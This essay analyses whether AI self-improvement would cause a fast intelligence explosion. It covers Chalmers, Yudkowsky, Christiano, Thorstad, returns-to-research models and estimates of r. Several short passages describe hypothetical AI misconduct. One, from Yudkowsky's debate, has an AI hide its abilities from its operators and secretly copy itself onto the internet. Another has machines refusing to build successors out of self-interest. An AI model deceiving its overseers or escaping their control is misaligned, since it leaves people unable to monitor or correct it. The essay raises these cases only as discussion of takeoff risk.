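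Good's reasoning comes in only at the third premise, where Chalmers adds an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, there may be no explosion even if each machine can design a better one, as Good said. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if each gain is half the size of the one before, so that 10% is followed by 5% and then 2.5%, intelligence never gets more than about 21% above its starting point, even though it keeps improving.

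Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He argues briefly that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably bring breakthroughs worth more than 10% in the next generation, because even small differences between people have large effects. His example is Turing, who was only modestly better at design than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Chalmers adds that even if returns did diminish, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. He later wrote that he was mildly disappointed that no commentator on his paper had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

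The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to scales that fit people's intuitive idea of intelligence, but people have no shared intuition about what "10% more intelligent" means.

Chalmers also allows for "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Wars, accidents, or a shortage of energy or money could do this. People might lose interest in building such machines or ban them. The machines themselves might decline to build successors, perhaps because they saw that being replaced was not in their interest. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely defeater, though far from certain. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point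 military academy whether the American government would try to prevent human-level AI, they agreed that it wouldn't, because if it did, a foreign power would build it first.

Chalmers's conclusion only loosely limits how slow a takeoff could be. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thinks "within years" would also be reasonable, but someone could accept every premise as he states it and expect a takeoff lasting several decades.

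### Why might it be quick?

People who expect a faster takeoff usually point out that a machine no smarter than a human researcher would still have practical advantages.

Copying is probably the most important advantage. A new human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, while a trained AI system is a set of files, and anyone with enough computers can run another copy at once. Chalmers credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with this idea of a "population explosion" among artificial researchers. Machines may also think faster than people, and, as Shanahan noted, they do not need to sleep. Suppose a company ran a thousand copies of a system as able as a good researcher, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, for all 168 hours of the week rather than 40. Together they would do as much thinking as 42,000 human researchers. That would answer much of the objection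 that one machine can't replace a whole field, though so many researchers often get in one another's way, and many would be waiting for experiments to finish.

The remaining advantage is access to the machine's own workings. In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky says that people have no historical experience of this, because humans have no documentation of their own source code and cannot make a second version of themselves to experiment on. An AI system could copy itself, alter the copy, compare the two and keep the better one. This is less direct with present systems, because a language model's abilities are stored in an enormous collection of numbers set by training, and nobody can simply read them and fix the bad ones. Improving such a model mostly means improving the training program or the data and then training again, which takes time and a great many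 computers. Human engineers already do this, but an AI that did it to itself would become a better engineer each time.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the rise of humans. Animals adapt to new problems hardly faster than natural selection allows, but people can imagine the results of an action before trying it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speed would leave people as far behind as people left animals. He wrote that the old rules would stop applying, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Warwick and Shah used the same phrase for what would follow a Turing test, but Vinge was describing what would happen once superhuman intelligence existed. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and admitted he had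 only analogies for what the world would look like a month or a day afterwards.

Vinge also saw a limit to what speed can do. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living. The same doubt applies to copying. A thousand fast copies of an average person would still think like average people, and most people don't know how to improve an AI system. They could study, and with centuries to spare they might learn a great deal. But the example yields 42,000 researchers only if the original was already a good researcher, and a machine can pass for a human without that skill.

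### One project or the whole economy?

In 2008 Yudkowsky had a long argument on a shared blog with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about who would benefit from these advantages. Yudkowsky expected a sudden and local takeoff, in which one project's AI becomes good enough at improving itself to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought intelligence was messy, with so many parts that no single insight would put one project far ahead. He expected developers to buy, copy and trade improvements, as firms do in other industries, so that the whole economy would advance together.

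They disagreed about how much of intelligence comes from a few general principles and how easily an improvement in one place spreads to others. If there is a compact secret to general intelligence, the first team to find it could gain an enormous lead, whereas if intelligence depends on thousands of useful tricks, nobody will find them all at once.

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for gradual progress and offered a testable definition. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts generalizes the rule, so that an eight-year doubling also comes before a two-year doubling, and so on. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the present doubling time at about 25 years. A four-year doubling means growth of about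 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest worldwide growth in history. He also noted that a slow takeoff implies a larger impact from AI before superintelligence arrives.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because worse versions are easier to make. The slightly worse AI would be almost as useful, so it would already have transformed the economy by the time the better one arrived. He expects the same pattern with self-improvement, where an AI that improves itself slowly will come before one that improves itself quickly. He accepts that there are exceptions to the pattern and regards nuclear weapons as the biggest.

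Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but denies that they will matter much. Physicists at the University of Chicago had a nuclear pile that was not quite critical only about an hour before they had the first critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% as well. He thinks the same holds for minds. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's equipment, yet they have not got 10% of the way to the Moon. A fairly small number of genetic changes gave the human line far more general abilities, so a similar threshold may exist for machines.

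He adds that an AI's motives could change suddenly even if its abilities grew smoothly. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but one that was certain of hiding everything might act. In one story he sketches, a laboratory's AI rebuilds itself into something deeply general, concludes that it should hide this from humans, and sets up a secret copy elsewhere on the internet. He stresses that this is only one possibility, meant to show that a smooth series of precursors need not produce smooth effects.

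Christiano replies to the chimpanzee argument that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness. The ability to do science or fly to the Moon was a side effect, so it could appear abruptly. Engineers do try to make AI useful, and useful things tend to improve steadily when people work on improving them. This seems the better explanation of why chimpanzees don't have even a partly successful space programme. It doesn't rule out a threshold, though. Yudkowsky says that evolution's discovery of one shows that it exists, regardless of what evolution selected for.

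Yudkowsky's point about regulation is harder to answer, and it affects Christiano's proposed test. An AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but design was not what delayed vaccines, and even an excellent self-driving system is worth little until officials allow it on the roads. World output could therefore stay on its usual path while AI became extremely capable, with no four-year doubling beforehand. Christiano would then be wrong by his own definition, even if AI's abilities had grown as gradually as he expected.

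Gradual progress can also be quick. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a computer simulation of the period between AI that can perform 20% of the tasks people do and AI that can perform all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective computing power in the largest training run, counting better algorithms as well as more chips. The median simulated time was three years, or a doubling every two or three months. Progress in the simulation speeds up smoothly as AI does a growing share of the research and people invest more money. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected significantly superhuman AI within a further year. Three years still counts as slow by the usual definition, but governments would have trouble keeping up.

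### Would the growth last?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes an assumption shared by Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), he is willing to suppose that machines may approach human intelligence and begin improving themselves, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. His objections apply to the last two claims in the chain and would hold even if a conversational test measured intelligence perfectly.

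Thorstad first points out that an intelligence explosion requires extremely fast growth. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which would be striking but not an explosion. Most models of an explosion instead use hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve becomes vertical on a definite date. In Bostrom's version this happens after 18 months. Many trends fit a hyperbolic curve only for a while. In a 1960 model based on past growth, world population became infinite by 2026, but the actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

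He then gives five reasons for doubt:

- An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- One step that refuses to speed up can hold back the whole process, a problem that people call a bottleneck.
- Any path of improvement eventually meets physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
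- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Thorstad has good evidence for the second. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars that companies spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Chip-makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each unit of research effort achieved only an eighteenth as much as at the start. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, and a more skilled angler helps but has fewer fish left to catch.

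For the fifth, he notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about a 33-million-fold increase. Hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains on the usual measures of performance.

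Thorstad's objections to Chalmers's Turing example are especially strong. The example is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy improvements were plentiful, so it can't show that returns will stay high through dozens of generations of machines. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, and they did not design computers. Even if the example concerned only design ability, Turing's computer would have to be a good designer, and it couldn't design anything. These objections leave the proportionality thesis with almost no direct support. The thesis could still be true, but Chalmers can't rest much on it.

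Bostrom's argument has a similar weakness. He treats the rate of improvement as skilled design effort divided by how hard the next improvement is. To get hyperbolic growth, he supposes that improvement becomes easier in proportion to the machine's intelligence. He supports this with the regular doubling of computer power, which he imagines happening under roughly constant effort, but the figures for chips show that the effort rose enormously.

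The best reply to Thorstad starts from the same figures. Chips kept improving at the same rate even though new ideas became eighteen times harder to find, because the industry kept increasing its research effort. That effort had to come from people, and only so many people can design chips. If AI systems did the research, each improvement would also increase the effort available for the next, since the same computers could run more or better researchers. The result depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty. Diminishing returns alone do not settle this, and Thorstad acknowledges that many proponents of a singularity include them in their models. Davidson's simulation, for example, uses an economic growth model in which ideas get harder to find, and it still produces a transition of about three years.

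Thorstad's fifth reason depends on the choice of scale, as Chalmers warned. Chess programs gain rating points steadily, but every additional 400 points of lead multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad could answer that this is only chess, and that anyone who talks about intelligence growing a thousandfold should say what they are measuring. That is a reasonable demand, which neither Good nor Chalmers has met.

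The growth also need not last long. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. He is arguing about machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, because his opponents are. But a takeoff could level off long before that and still put AI well ahead of every human researcher within a year or two, so his case is considerably weaker against a short, steep rise than against an explosion that ends in such machines.

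### Chatting and designing AI

Chalmers shows that the self-improvement argument can be made without the word "intelligence". It requires an ability that helps a system build other systems with even more of that ability, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about. His example of such an ability is programming. People can plausibly build systems that program better than they do, and those systems could plausibly build better ones. Conversation doesn't meet the first requirement, because being charming for fifteen minutes doesn't help a machine build a more charming one.

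The process might then begin with a system far below human level in most respects. Chalmers mentions this mainly as a possibility, since people are the only clear example of something that can design minds, but it means that a failed Turing test would not be reassuring. Judges usually identified GPT-4o as a machine, though it is a capable programmer. A machine that was very good at AI research might be even easier to identify, since its developers would have no reason to teach it to hide what it knows.

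A machine can also pass the Turing test without being able to do research. Goostman could not have designed its successor, whatever it achieved in 2014. The persona prompt that helped GPT-4.5 pass did not make it better at programming. Even a perfect test of general intelligence wouldn't settle whether a machine could do AI research because, as Thorstad says of Turing's contemporaries, being intelligent is not the same as being able to design intelligent machines.

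There is some reason to expect skill at conversation and skill at AI research to develop together. Good (1962) thought that people would be able to program computers effectively in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible, because translation would require a deep analysis of meaning. People now program computers by typing requests, and the language models that carry them out learnt to chat and to write code from the same kind of training. A model that holds a long, demanding conversation about neural networks probably knows something useful about them. But AI research also involves choosing which ideas to try, running experiments that take weeks, and noticing when a promising result is a mistake, and two hours of questions from a judge wouldn't test any of these abilities.

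## Would AI research by AI speed up or fizzle out?

The best reply to Thorstad is that the outcome depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. Economists model this with a short equation, and several researchers have recently tried to estimate its parameters from the history of AI. Most of their central estimates fall a little above the threshold between speeding up and slowing down, but the margins of error usually extend well below it.

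### The model

Software efficiency, S, is how much useful work AI systems get out of a fixed stock of computers. If S doubles, the same machines can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. In a software intelligence explosion, better software drives runaway AI progress without any growth in hardware. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software because a company can use an improved program for research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

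The economist Charles Jones published the basic equation in 1995 to describe technology in whole economies. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant, it is

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · E^λ

Here dS/dt is the rate at which S improves and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in the same time. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the percentage growth that a given number of researchers can achieve.

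With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model always slows down. But suppose AI systems do all the research. Then effort is proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Putting S in place of E gives

dS/dt = c · S^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant that sets the starting pace. The percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to S^(λ−β). Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder.

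The outcome depends on the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If r is exactly 1, doublings come at regular intervals, so growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the AI systems keep improving themselves, but each doubling takes longer than the last and the process fizzles out.

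### Two cases

This example assumes that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes three months. If r is 1.2, β is 0.83 and each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, β is 1.43 and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.9 months | 3 months | 9.8 months |
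| Tenth doubling | 1.1 months | 3 months | 43 months |
| Time for all ten | 19 months | 30 months | 13 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With r = 1.2, the total time for all doublings, 3 + 2.7 + 2.4 + … months, never exceeds about 27 months, so on paper efficiency becomes infinite a little over two years after the start. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and the total time grows without limit.

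Efficiency can grow quickly at first even when r is below 1. With r = 0.7, it grows nearly eightfold in the first year, compared with sixteenfold for r = 1 and almost thirty-twofold for r = 1.2. The cases diverge dramatically only later, so someone watching the first few months from outside could easily mistake a process that will fizzle for one that will run away.

The ratio r doesn't determine how quickly the doublings shorten, which depends on the difference between λ and β. Suppose researchers get in each other's way more, so that λ is 0.5, but r is still 1.2. Each doubling then takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and the total comes to about 53 months instead of 27. People who treat an estimate of r as an estimate of takeoff speed leave out the difference between λ and β.

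### Why the curve stops short of infinity

Nobody working on these models seems to expect infinite efficiency. Any task takes some minimum amount of computation, and a fixed stock of computers can do only so much computation in a day, so S has a ceiling. As software nears it, the remaining gains get smaller and harder to find. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 for this reason, and say nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

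AI may also stop improving before it reaches the limits set by physics. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best possible program on the same hardware. An AI could also run short of data about things people seldom write down, or stall early because of some weakness in the system that began the process.

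In the r = 1.2 case, the limit on software improvement affects the size of the explosion far more than when it ends. If the software can improve a thousandfold, the explosion ends after about 19 months. If it can improve a millionfold, the explosion ends after about 25 months, and the final system is a thousand times more efficient than in the first case. Even if we knew whether r exceeds 1, we would know little about what the world would look like afterwards.

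Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford University, adds an obstacle that the equation leaves out. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each discovery sped up research immediately. In practice, a company designs a model, trains it, puts it to work, and only then benefits from its greater ability. Ord calls the length of this loop the generation time. He proves that the curve can become vertical only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many loops to fit into a finite period. Chalmers's speed explosion meets this condition, because each round takes half as long as the last. If the loop has a minimum length, only finitely many loops fit into any finite period, so finite gains per loop, however large, cannot produce infinity.

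In the r = 1.2 case, 27 months of continuous improvement would raise efficiency to about 29 billion times its starting value. If a new model instead arrived only once every three months, and the automated workforce stayed the same size in between, efficiency would reach several hundred times its starting value over the same period. That would still be extraordinary, and the assumption of a three-month gap is not especially pessimistic. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can already take three months or more, though companies can also improve a finished model without retraining it from the beginning.

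Ord thinks it quite plausible that growth would go through three phases. Automation would first shorten each cycle of AI research, so growth would speed up. Once the cycle reached its minimum length, growth would settle into an exponential much faster than today's. Finally, growth would level off as the software approached its ceiling. Such a takeoff could be fast by the usual definition without ever following the hyperbolic curve that gives the singularity its name.

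He also warns against reading too much into a period of acceleration. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, many people would conclude that it was heading for a vertical curve. Growth rates that kept rising by ten points a month would never produce one. (Ord's own r is the exponent 1+λ−β. It equals 1 at the same dividing line, but its other values are not comparable with the estimates of λ/β below.)

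### Estimating r

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which supplied Thorstad's chip figures and found the same trend in farming. The chip figures are less discouraging for an explosion than they look. When progress is steady, growth in effort exactly offsets growth in difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of effort. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times, while research effort rose about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That gives an r of about 5, meaning that each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of output, even though ideas for better chips got much harder to find.

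Chan and colleagues caution that Bloom's group measured effort in dollars, which covers equipment as well as people, so an estimate for labour alone would be lower. Once the researchers are software, the relevant value of r is the one for software.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied that question in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that they divided the pace of software progress in several fields by the growth in research input and got a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then wrote a Forethought paper on how quick and how big an intelligence explosion would be. Their central value was 1.2, based on computer vision data, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Both papers are about what happens after AI systems can do all of the research.

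In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made their own estimates and explained why those estimates should not be trusted very far. They wrote it for Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI progress. They used the number of academic papers in a field as a measure of research effort, and the fall in the computing needed to train a system to a given standard as a measure of progress.

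The estimate for language models was 1.89. But it measures research input by counting papers on language, which leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision. The measure of research output is no better, because only an average rate of progress was available and it had to be assumed constant.

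They then measured effort by OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Its staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year and its spending on computing by about 3.7. If computing takes two-thirds of the research budget, total input grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year, while software efficiency tripled. Those numbers give an r of about 0.96, half the figure from counting papers. This method has the opposite fault, since it ignores researchers outside the company. Academic research probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate.

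| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 | several fields |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | chess programs |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | language models, by papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | computer vision, by papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | about 0.96 | none given | language models, by OpenAI's growth |
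| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | several measures of efficiency, by laboratory staff |

The estimate for chess programs comes from a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho. The rows are less independent than they look, since the same few people produced most of the estimates and computer vision appears more than once. Only one range lies entirely above 1, and it depends on counting papers.

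The estimates also assume that experiments will not run short of computers. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if the hardware for experiments stayed fixed and researchers could only partly compensate, all their estimates would fall by a factor of three, to below 1.

Estimates of r from historical data may be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly over the period the data cover. Some software advances, such as the Transformer, bring large gains only at large scale, so some of the progress credited to research may be due to greater computing power. If so, r would be lower than estimated in an explosion with fixed hardware. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, and counting these would raise r.

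Ho and Whitfill have a more basic worry about the equation. Jones wrote it for economies in which the number of researchers and the level of technology grow by a few per cent a year, but an explosion would involve growth by many orders of magnitude. The equation also places no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately. But some experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones, however many researchers there are.

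### How fast, if r is above 1?

Chan and colleagues used the three estimates based on papers to project a timetable. They averaged the figures for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.39. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of training. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

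They offer this as an illustration that holds only if r stays constant and nothing else gets in the way. The speed also depends heavily on setting λ to 1.40. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. Ord and Tadepalli both limit λ to 1, since people duplicate work. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ = 1 and about 44 if λ = 0.5. The process also needs enough room for improvement. Software would have to become about 360 times as efficient in the original calculation, and nearly 4,000 times as efficient with λ = 1, before progress was ten times as fast.

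The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped create modern neural networks, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They also include Eth and Davidson, and the calculation uses Ho and Whitfill's numbers. The paper is therefore good evidence that prominent researchers take a software intelligence explosion seriously, but it adds no new measurement of r.

The starting pace is also very uncertain. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company could already run the equivalent of at least two million researchers, if it had an AI of expert ability that cost no more to run than present systems. They divide the roughly 10¹³ tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI can generate each day by the number an AI produces on a research task that would take a person a working day. Going from thousands of human researchers to millions of automated ones could make the first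 doubling come much sooner than 4.5 months. How much sooner again depends on λ, and on whether enough computing power would be left for the automated researchers' experiments.

### More copies or more abilities?

Everything so far concerns efficiency. Ord observes that this kind of equation describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers grow in number but don't get smarter, so Vinge's doubt about the fast dog applies to it. Tadepalli points out that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

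Tadepalli, an economist at the research group GovAI, separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

Neither greater efficiency nor greater capability is enough by itself. If efficiency rises but some tasks still need people, those tasks hold back everything else. If capability rises but efficiency does not, the company has to spread the same computers over more tasks, and the number of automated researchers never grows. Each kind of progress has its own return, and progress accelerates only if both returns exceed 1. Unlike Eth and Davidson, Tadepalli never assumes full automation. In his model, people always have some tasks left, but an explosion can still happen if that remainder shrinks fast enough.

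He argues that efficiency should be measured by the cost of running a model, because that determines how many automated researchers a company can afford. Most earlier estimates used the cost of training a model. Good data on running costs are scarce, so he gives them half the weight and divides the rest among three measures of training. He estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff at the leading laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second gives 1.07.

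The individual measures disagree widely. Dividing each by the growth in staff gives these values of r:

- The falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware, gives about 1.36. It comes from a small set of models over about a year and a half.
- The falling amount of computing needed to train language models to a fixed standard, between 2012 and 2023, gives about 1.15.
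- The same measure for programs that classify images gives 1.07.
- Gains that do not depend on having more computers give about 0.1. Researchers retrained old designs with and without particular innovations, and found that nearly all the progress between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that pay off at larger scale.

The last figure, which is the lowest, may be too pessimistic, since companies already have very large computers and can keep using the methods that suit them. But a software intelligence explosion is by definition progress without more hardware, so the lowest figure is the relevant one if new advances keep needing more hardware before they produce gains.

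The choice of divisor matters as much. If Tadepalli had counted computing for experiments as a research input, as Ho and Whitfill do, his efficiency return would have been 0.8. If he had used the growth in research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which he puts at only about 23% a year, it would have been above 4. So the answer depends on whose work is credited with the progress, which is partly a matter of judgement.

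Tadepalli's estimate for capability is more original. It uses time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to bigger computers. He estimates how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. The resulting return is 3.45, well above 1.

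This method is a clever way to measure something nobody can observe directly, but the evidence behind it is thin. The spread of task lengths comes from 96 tasks that METR timed people doing. The proportion of long tasks is crucial, yet it depends on only 15 tasks that took more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while research projects often last for months. Ord also argues against equating the time horizon with general research ability. Even an infinite horizon would show only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, and the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn as it goes.

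To allow for this uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range. Both returns exceeded 1, as an explosion requires, in 49% of runs. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of runs, so he thinks it is the more likely limit. He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence.

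The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure, which is mainly the rate of efficiency progress. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth.

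Even Tadepalli's central estimate, an r of 1.07, doesn't give a fast takeoff. In the simple model, with λ = 1 and growth starting at the rate he measured, the first doubling takes nine months and each later one is only about 4% shorter than the last. Progress would take roughly fifteen years to become ten times as fast. Tadepalli would count this as a software intelligence explosion because growth accelerates without any increase in hardware or people, but Chan and colleagues use the term for years of progress in months. They and Tadepalli therefore disagree less about whether r exceeds 1 than about how far above 1 it is, and a fast takeoff depends on how far.

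His model leaves out some ways AI could speed up research. For example, it would treat AI that chose research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, though other forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

Better data on the past may not settle the matter. Ord points out that if growth need not follow a fixed power of S, no record of returns over a finite period can prove that the growth curve will become vertical. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times. Ho and Whitfill prefer experiments. They propose randomly assigning researchers different amounts of computing power to see how much less those with little of it discover, and checking whether methods that work in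 small training runs also work in large ones. Testing methods at the largest scale would require a leading company's computers, so few outsiders could do it.

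## Does more intelligence mean faster progress?

The estimates of r describe what happens when research effort grows, but a project with cleverer and faster thinkers still has to wait for experiments, machines and permission. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster while the rest takes as long as before. The project now takes 10.9 days, about nine times faster. If AI speeds up only half of the work, the project takes 50.5 days, about twice as fast. A still faster AI would hardly help, because the remaining 10 or 50 days don't shrink. To finish the project 50 times faster, AI would have to speed up 99% of the work.

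People can often substitute one kind of work for another, but this arithmetic assumes they can't. A researcher with time to think might plan one good experiment instead of running ten careless ones. Optimists and sceptics about a fast takeoff disagree mainly about how far such substitution can go.

### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) builds the same problem into a model of a whole economy. The published version starts from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that fast-improving industries, such as farming and more recently manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving ones, perhaps including many services, take up a growing share. Once machines make food cheap, people spend the savings on things that machines haven't made cheap, rather than on vastly more food.

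"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models an economy that needs many different tasks, where plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. Machines take over a few more tasks from people each year, which raises the share of income going to the owners of machines. But the tasks already automated keep getting cheaper, which lowers that share. The two effects can cancel out, so automation can continue for a very long time while the economy grows at a steady rate. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", so even an economy that has automated 99% of its tasks is limited by how quickly the last 1% improves.

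Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls the slow tasks "weak links". A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones still thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make the American economy grow faster than the roughly 2% a year it has averaged for 150 years, though he expects weak links to slow the acceleration.

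### What AI research has to wait for

AI researchers work on computers, so they avoid many of the delays that hold up medicine or engineering, but they still have to test their ideas. Testing a change usually means training one model with it and one without it, which takes a lot of computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models. The other 90% went on experiments and other training that never reached a public product. If a company had the two million automated researchers that Chan and colleagues imagine, each would get a tiny share of the computing power, and running the researchers would use some of it.

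A successful idea then has to go into a new model, which can mean months of training. The largest gains may also need the largest training runs, since most past software progress paid off mainly at scale. Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what could follow:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is a model's ability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of computing used in training. Suppose T is 10. Improving A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. If AI progress worked this way, a software explosion on a fixed stock of computers would soon stop. On a more hopeful reading of the same history, researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that keep improving on a fixed number of machines while companies kept buying bigger computers, so they may find some once they look. Tadepalli's simulations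 leave out both kinds of delay, so they don't help settle the question.

If AI progress does need more hardware, it has to wait for that hardware to be built. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, separates the feedback loop in which AI improves software from those in which it designs better chips or helps to produce more of them. A new chip factory takes years to build, however clever its designers are. So far companies have got more computing by spending more. The computing used to train notable models has grown four to five times a year since 2010, and the world's stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3 times a year. The world economy grows by only a few per cent a year, so spending on chips can't keep growing like this for long, a limit Cunningham and colleagues describe as running out of GDP.

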